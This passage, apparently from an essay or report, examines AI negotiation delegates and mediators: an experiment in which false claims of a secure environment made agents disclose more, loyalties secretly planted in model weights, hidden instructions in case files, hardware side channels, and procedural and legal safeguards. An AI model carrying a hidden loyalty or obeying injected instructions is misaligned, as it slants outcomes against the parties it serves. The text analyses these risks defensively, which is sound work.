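An AI delegate might reveal more if it believes it is in a sealed environment. Bottazzi and Park tested this in March with ten models (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). Each model acted for an inventor and answered an investor's question about an invention. The models were told in their instructions that the environment would delete everything if the two sides made no deal. Across 2,000 runs, a judge model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

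| Evidence about the environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not secure | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and a tool reporting a valid attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a tool reporting a failed attestation | 0.091 |

None of the runs had a secure environment, and the tool's reports were invented. A false statement alone raised disclosure by 47%. The tool's reassurance added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. When the tool reported a valid attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. All ten models disclosed less when the tool reported a failure.

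A dishonest operator might therefore obtain a party's secrets by telling that party's agent that the environment is secure. An outsider who wanted the talks to fail could fake a failed attestation to make the agents too guarded to find a deal. The models in the experiment could not tell whether the tool's report was true, because it reached them only as text in their input and a language model runs the same way on a secure machine as on an ordinary one.

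The principal should therefore not leave this check to the agent. Separate software on the principal's own computer can verify the signature and hashes, and withhold secrets from the agent until both checks pass. If the other party or the operator supplied this software, the principal would have to trust someone the check is meant to guard against.

Bottazzi and Park used disclosure to measure whether a model believed it was safe, though a model might have other reasons to speak or stay silent. In an earlier test, they had AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate under similar promises of confidentiality. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary games, so promising confidentiality does not reliably lead agents to cooperate.

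### An attested model can still be slanted

Remote attestation shows that the agreed model ran with the agreed instructions, but it "does not certify that the model made a good decision," Bicakci writes. If someone planted a secret loyalty in the model before the parties chose it, the hash covers that loyalty along with the rest of the weights. The mediator could then propose 128 instead of 120, and every signature would still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, since it shows only that the committed weights produced the price.

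Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors, which is difficult because audits often miss hidden loyalties. Attestation makes such audits more useful because the parties can confirm that the version in their negotiation is the one the auditor tested. If they can also confirm that the prompt and software match the agreed ones, a slanted price is more likely to come from the weights or the parties' inputs.

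Those inputs may contain a prompt injection, and the attestation would confirm only that the model read the document as the seller sent it. Bicakci's design for grant applications tries to catch injections before the model sees the text by extracting the visible text, removing invisible characters and flagging phrases that look like instructions. The record includes hashes of the original and cleaned versions and a report of anything suspicious. Bicakci acknowledges that prompt injection remains an open problem, and an instruction disguised as an ordinary argument could get through.

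A developer could in principle also prove how it trained the model. Allen and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors could later run agreed checks on the data without seeing it. This might let them search for poisoned conversations in data that the parties to a negotiation could never obtain. But training involves far more computation than a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 512-token sample with a 13-billion-parameter model, and a full training run uses vastly more text. Even with a complete proof of training, auditors would still have to recognise the harmful examples.

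### Side channels and states

A trusted execution environment is only as secure as its hardware. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use. For example, a long answer takes longer to produce than a short one, so an observer may learn something about the answer without reading it. Duddu and He prevent this leak by making every answer the same number of tokens long, but they do not study attacks on the hardware itself. Schlegel and Sun cite demonstrated attacks that exploited a processor's cache timing, its speculative execution (running instructions before it knows whether they are needed), and its memory access patterns.

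The operator is well placed to attack the hardware because the machine is in the operator's building. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, notes that Nvidia's documentation excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the H100 protects against. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2025 that the H100 and its successor, the H200, did not secure data in their own memory the way processors such as Intel's do, and did not guarantee that they would erase it. Operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again between uses, so the parties relied partly on the operator to ensure that their data was deleted.

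The chip maker could undermine the system more completely, because anyone with its signing keys could forge an attestation for any software, and the forgery would pass all three of Bicakci's checks. Two companies haggling over a machine may reasonably accept this risk, since Intel and Nvidia have little interest in the price.

States have more reason to worry, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. A government negotiating with the United States or one of its allies would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a key or secretly required the companies to add a weakness. In Duddu and He's system, the parties verify the graphics processor through an online service that Nvidia runs, so they also depend on Nvidia during the negotiation.

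Two states could instead run the same open-weight model on machines that each controls, then compare the results. Ordinary arithmetic can give slightly different answers on different machines, but a whole-number version like Sable's should give identical text everywhere. Any mismatch would show that one machine had made an error or that someone had interfered. Each state would need both sides' inputs, so this method would suit drafting a shared text better than searching for a deal that fits each side's secret limits.

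Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trusting a chip maker for the result. Their cost would hardly matter for a treaty, since proving 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would cost $64 at Sable's price. The states could both run the model in a trusted execution environment and require a proof. If the hardware's security failed, their secrets could leak, but nobody could pass off another model's text as the agreed model's. The proof would have to keep both sides' inputs hidden, which Sable's does not.

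## Procedures and laws that limit an intermediary's power

Attestation can show which model ran, but not whether it was fair. Even when parties cannot prove that an intermediary is neutral, they can limit what it can do without their seeing it. Negotiators have long done this with human interpreters and mediators, whose neutrality could not be proved either. Each procedure in the table works against a particular kind of bias.

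| Procedure | Slant it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each side brings its own interpreter | Changes to spoken wording | A second interpreter, and pauses to resolve disagreements |
| The parties agree which written text is binding | Differences between translations of the agreement | Expert comparison of every version before signing |
| Everyone works from a single draft | Different accounts of the terms to each side | Many rounds of revision |
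| The parties fix a rule for dividing gains in advance | A lopsided split of the surplus | Bargaining over the rule, and some lost deals |
| Mediators from rival developers each make a proposal | A bias peculiar to one model | Several fees, and more companies that know both sides' secrets |
| A person reviews the final terms | Strange or missing clauses | Professional fees and delay |

None of these stops an intermediary from misusing what a party tells it in private. The parties depend on technical protection or on professional and legal duties to prevent that.

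### Interpreters and binding texts

When two leaders meet, each usually brings an interpreter, who by convention translates their own leader's words. The other side's interpreter understands both languages, so they can object to a mistranslation. In the machine sale, the seller's AI interpreter might turn "I could not easily go below 125 at this stage" into "I cannot go below 125". If the buyer's own system also hears the original, it can restore the hedge before the buyer decides what to offer.

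Using a second AI system to check the first fails if both run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake. It also gives less protection to a party if AI systems handle that party's language badly. An interpreter helps only with the words somebody asks them to check. Menelik had his own interpreter at Wuchale but missed the discrepancy in the treaty.

For written agreements, the parties can decide in advance which versions count. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states concluded in 1969, supplies the rules if they do not:

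1. If the parties have authenticated a treaty in several languages, each version has equal authority, unless they agree that one of them prevails.
2. Any other translation is authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree to it.
3. Readers presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic version.
4. If a difference remains after they have applied the ordinary methods of interpretation, and no version prevails, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in the light of the treaty's purpose.

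Under the fourth rule, Italy could not have relied only on the Italian version of the Wuchale treaty. Under the second, a translation that an AI interpreter produced during the talks has no authority of its own. But a negotiator may have agreed to the treaty because of that translation, and Article 33 does not undo that agreement.

The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel has equally authentic English, Arabic and Hebrew versions, but the English one prevails if they diverge, so neither side gained an advantage from its own language. This arrangement works less well for a party that has to rely on somebody else's translation of the prevailing text, so each side needs an expert who can compare the versions before it signs.

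### A single draft

At the Camp David talks of September 1978, which preceded the Egyptian–Israeli treaty, the American mediators used a single negotiating text, a method associated with the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. They listened to both delegations and wrote a draft that bound neither side. They then repeatedly asked each side what was wrong with it and revised it, going through about 23 drafts in 13 days. President Jimmy Carter did not ask the two leaders to accept or reject the result until the end.

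A shared draft makes it harder for a mediator to give each party a different account of the terms. Software can also mark every change. If an AI mediator replaced "delivery by 1 March" with "prompt delivery", the buyer would see the edit and could ask who wanted it.

The drafter still has considerable power, because the parties mostly discuss what is already on the page. Important promises may also be left out of the text. Carter left Camp David believing that the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, had promised to build no new settlements while talks on Palestinian autonomy continued. Begin maintained that he had promised only a three-month freeze, and the shared text could not settle the dispute because it did not include the promise.

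Because Adri keeps each party's reasons confidential, the other party could see the price rise from 120 to 128 without learning why. Making the criticisms public would expose an unexplained change, but it would also discourage parties from being candid. As a compromise, the mediator could give both parties a written reason for each change, and the parties could take turns writing the first draft.

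### A division rule agreed in advance

A shared draft does not reveal whether a price is fair. The parties can restrict the mediator's choice of price by agreeing on a rule before it hears anything from either of them. Suppose the buyer and seller have already settled on 120 and agree to split any further gain equally. Fast delivery costs the seller *c* and is worth *v* to the buyer, so the new price must be

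120 + (*c* + *v*)/2

With *c* = 5 and *v* = 15, the price is 130. To propose 134 under the rule, a mediator would have to falsely claim that *c* and *v* add up to 28, for example by saying that fast delivery costs the seller 13, which an invoice could disprove. Without the rule, it could propose 134 without saying anything false.

The rule does not stop the parties from giving false figures. Either party can still gain by exaggerating, but if both do, they may lose the improvement altogether.

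Freezing the price would be simpler, and Yang and Nyarko's mediator nearly always left it unchanged. But in the machine sale, the seller would reject fast delivery if the price were frozen, because nothing would cover its cost.

The choice of rule can also favour one party. A manufacturer with hundreds of past cases knows which rules have suited it, but a first-time buyer has no such experience to draw on. The parties should also agree on the deal from which they measure gains, because splitting the gains over an existing deal evenly leaves any unfair price in that deal in place.

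The parties may not need anyone's valuation of goods that they can divide. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that applies to mine the deep seabed may have to propose an area large enough for two operations, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses which part to reserve. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which part it will keep. This procedure protects the chooser only if the chooser can judge the parts, so the applicant must also hand over its data.

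### Several mediators

If the parties want a mediator to exercise judgement, they can use three mediators built on rival developers' models and agree in advance to take the middle price. Suppose two propose 120 and the third, which secretly favours the seller, proposes 128. The average would be about 122.67, but the middle price is still 120. One biased mediator cannot move the result outside the range of the other two, so anyone who wanted a price outside that range would have to corrupt two developers' models.

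A party can avoid that obstacle by slanting the mediators through the case file. All three read the same documents, so one hidden instruction could affect them all. Biases the models learned from the same public text would also remain. At Adri's base price, three mediations would cost $897.

Taking the middle of several mediators' proposed prices settles only the price. If three mediators propose different combinations of price, delivery date and warranty, taking the middle value of each term could produce a package that none of them would recommend. The parties would then have to vote on whole packages or let a person choose.

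### Human review

A lawyer or experienced negotiator who reads the final terms can catch a missing delivery date or a courier who charges 13 for a service that others sell for 5, but cannot tell from a price of 128 that a neutral mediator would have proposed 120. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that a consumer may never see the options an agent rejected or how it reached its decision. A reviewer who sees only the final terms has the same problem.

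The reviewer could ask the mediator for those rejected options, but the same mediator would compile the list. Giving the reviewer both sides' private limits would allow a proper check, but the parties would then have to trust the reviewer as well as the mediator. For a small dispute, an hour of a lawyer's time may cost as much as the mediation.

Many treaties take effect only after ratification, which leaves time for review. Reviewers still face pressure to approve, because rejecting one clause could reopen negotiation of all the others. Review probably helps most when somebody has decided beforehand which findings would stop the signing.

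### What human mediators owe the parties

Human mediators also work in private, and their profession relies on rules of conduct. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution all adopted the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (2005), a widely used American code. Four of the duties in the code directly concern slant.

Self-determination means that the parties make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. An AI provider can easily leave the final vote to them, but ensuring that the vote is informed is harder, as in the example of the buyer who accepts 134. According to the code, a human mediator cannot personally guarantee this either, but should suggest outside advice where appropriate, and an AI provider could do the same.

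A mediator who cannot be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias and prejudice, must withdraw. The provider of an AI mediator can run swap tests and publish the smallest bias they would have detected, but it cannot withdraw a model because of a bias it has not found.

A mediator must also look for conflicts of interest and disclose them. The parties may then agree to continue, unless the conflict would undermine the integrity of the mediation. A provider could meet most of this duty today by stating who pays it, which company supplies the model, and how many cases each party has brought. The buyer of the machine would then learn that the manufacturer is a major client. The provider could also publish its system prompt, but it could not disclose a loyalty that someone else had hidden in the model.

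Under the duty of confidentiality, a mediator may not pass on what a party says in private, "directly or indirectly", without that party's consent. A provider can restrict its staff's access to the records and delete them. Indirect disclosure is harder to prevent, since it arguably includes any proposal from which the other side can calculate a secret limit.

The code also forbids fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement. A provider can comply by charging a flat fee, as Adri does. But a rule about fees does not cover how a model is trained, and a model rewarded for settlements during training may acquire the incentive the ban is meant to remove.

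Practising mediators do not always follow their training. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, and one who handles workplace disputes said, "Sometimes I'll break rules if it feels right." Mediators in business disputes and small-claims courts were more directive than those in divorce and workplace cases. A fair comparison would therefore judge an AI mediator against what human mediators actually do as well as against their code of conduct.

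The interviews also led the researchers to see that an AI assistant may have to rank the wishes of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client, and any ranking will disappoint somebody. The American code treats the parties' self-determination as fundamental, but an operator can set a different order in a prompt that the parties never see. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that draft guidelines for generative AI in mediation exist but that nobody enforces them yet.

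### Information fiduciaries

A professional code has little force against a company outside the profession. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed making digital companies "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality like those of doctors and lawyers. Such duties would forbid an AI mediator's operator from using the seller's minimum price of 100 to advise a buyer next month.

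In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen argue that the idea fits badly with how these companies work. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If users' interests conflicted with profits, they argue, directors would have to break one duty to fulfil the other, unless lawmakers said which came first. They also doubt that a company whose profits depend on exploiting its users' data can be loyal to them without changing its business. Finally, they fear that the label would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and weaken support for stronger regulation.

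In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that the first objection rests on a confusion between the company and its directors. The company would owe a duty to users, while its directors would owe theirs under corporate law. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so if the law required the company to be loyal to users, they could not order it to be disloyal for the shareholders' sake. Tuch adds that directors who intentionally make a company break the law can be personally liable, even if doing so increased profits. Firms such as Goldman Sachs already owe duties to clients when they act as investment advisers, and courts have not found this incompatible with corporate law.

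Tuch answers the second objection by arguing that strong self-interest is often the reason to impose a fiduciary duty. If companies had to change their practices to comply, that might be a benefit. He does not claim the proposal is the best available, and he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

Tuch's reply on corporate law is convincing. A director of the mediation provider could not defend an instruction favouring repeat customers by pointing to the income it brought in. But this helps only if someone finds the instruction. The reply also concerns a conflict between users and shareholders, whereas a mediator has two users, and a lower price is better for one and worse for the other. Loyalty to both therefore has to mean something closer to the mediator's duties of impartiality and confidentiality than to getting each the best price.

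The idea fits delegates better, because each has one principal. Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to analyse AI agents' loyalty, discretion and information advantages, but finds that conventional remedies have limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains an agent's model and the company that offers the agent to users, especially in areas such as finance and health care. The duty would cover the task the user delegated and prohibit undisclosed conflicts of interest. They found no current requirement to disclose such conflicts.

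Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the fiduciary proposal never took hold in law. Marks also describes a newer argument by Balkin and Ian Ayres that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards because they have no intentions. This approach would suit cases of bias that nobody planned, because the buyer would need to show that the mediator fell short of the standard without proving that anyone meant to favour the seller.

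In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, may revive the idea for AI agents that act for consumers. The June draft included a duty of loyalty to the user and limits on making money from user data, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The bill would also require certain online platforms to give authorised agents access on the same terms as their users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It focuses on shopping and similar activities, so it would do little for two companies that share a mediator.

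### The EU AI Act and arbitration rules

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to alternative dispute resolution, the settling of disputes outside court. They class a system as high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties and a dispute-resolution body is meant to use the system to interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to the facts.

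Arbitration normally qualifies because an arbitrator's award binds the parties much as a court judgment does. Mediation ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, so it normally does not qualify. The boundary is not always clear, since parties can ask a court to make a mediated settlement enforceable. The Commission leaves such questions to be decided case by case under national law. In consumer disputes, it is enough that the outcome binds the trader.

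This puts most of the intermediaries discussed here outside the high-risk class. Under the law, the buyer's right to refuse 128 is a reason for lighter regulation, although that right does little to protect the buyer's share of the surplus. The draft also excludes tools that parties and their lawyers use for themselves in court, and the same reasoning would exclude delegates. It excludes software that transcribes court hearings, despite the acknowledged risk that errors could affect people's rights. The Commission would probably also exclude a system that only translates.

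An arbitration provider can claim an exemption from the high-risk class for a system that does narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting incoming claims by type, but not if the system also recommends which claims to admit. Adding a human check does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for this category to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers often replace their underlying models, so a system's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to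 European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

Some protections apply even to systems that are not classed as high-risk. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A buyer therefore learns that the mediator is a machine, but not who wrote its instructions. For consumer disputes, the Commission points to 2025 amendments to a separate directive, under which parties must be told of any automated decision-making and may ask for a human to review the outcome.

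Arbitration bodies have mostly issued their own guidance. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to AI. They also bar arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record without telling the parties and giving them a chance to respond. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline likewise keeps the decision with the arbitrator, and includes a model agreement and procedural orders on the use of AI. Neither document is binding unless the parties or the arbitrators adopt it.

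In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing the award. This keeps a person responsible, but a reviewer who starts from a draft may be slower to question it than one who starts from the evidence.

### Who is liable

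Suppose the buyer discovers that the price of 128 was slanted and wants the lost 8 back. If the seller hid an instruction in a document, the buyer may have an ordinary claim for fraud against the seller. If the provider wrote the slant into the system prompt, the buyer may have a claim under the service contract, though its terms may limit what the provider has to pay. The buyer usually has no contract with the model's developer. If the slant came from accidental bias, it is unclear who, if anyone, is at fault. Genasci Smith and colleagues treat liability for harm to an agent's user as an open question, and liability for a slanted mediation is also open.

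Existing consumer and product law only partly covers the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues describe concerned exaggerated marketing. A provider that advertised neutral mediation while favouring repeat clients would resemble those cases more than one that promised nothing. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad price alone.

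Confidentiality may also prevent a victim from proving their case. In *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011), a client accused his own lawyers of pressing him into a poor settlement during a mediation. The California Supreme Court held that he could not use their private discussions about the mediation as evidence, even though he was suing the lawyers rather than the other side. A party that wants the right to audit an AI mediator later should therefore include that right in the agreement to mediate and check that local law allows it.

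States have even fewer remedies. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state can challenge a treaty it signed because of fraud, but only if another negotiating state committed the fraud. A loyalty planted in the mediator by a developer or an outside government would not qualify. Article 48 allows a challenge based on an error about a fact essential to the state's consent, but not if the state contributed to the error or had reason to notice it. A state that had agreed to use an untested mediator might lose its challenge for that reason. If the error concerns only the wording, the treaty remains valid and the parties can correct the text, but this usually requires the agreement of the side that benefited.
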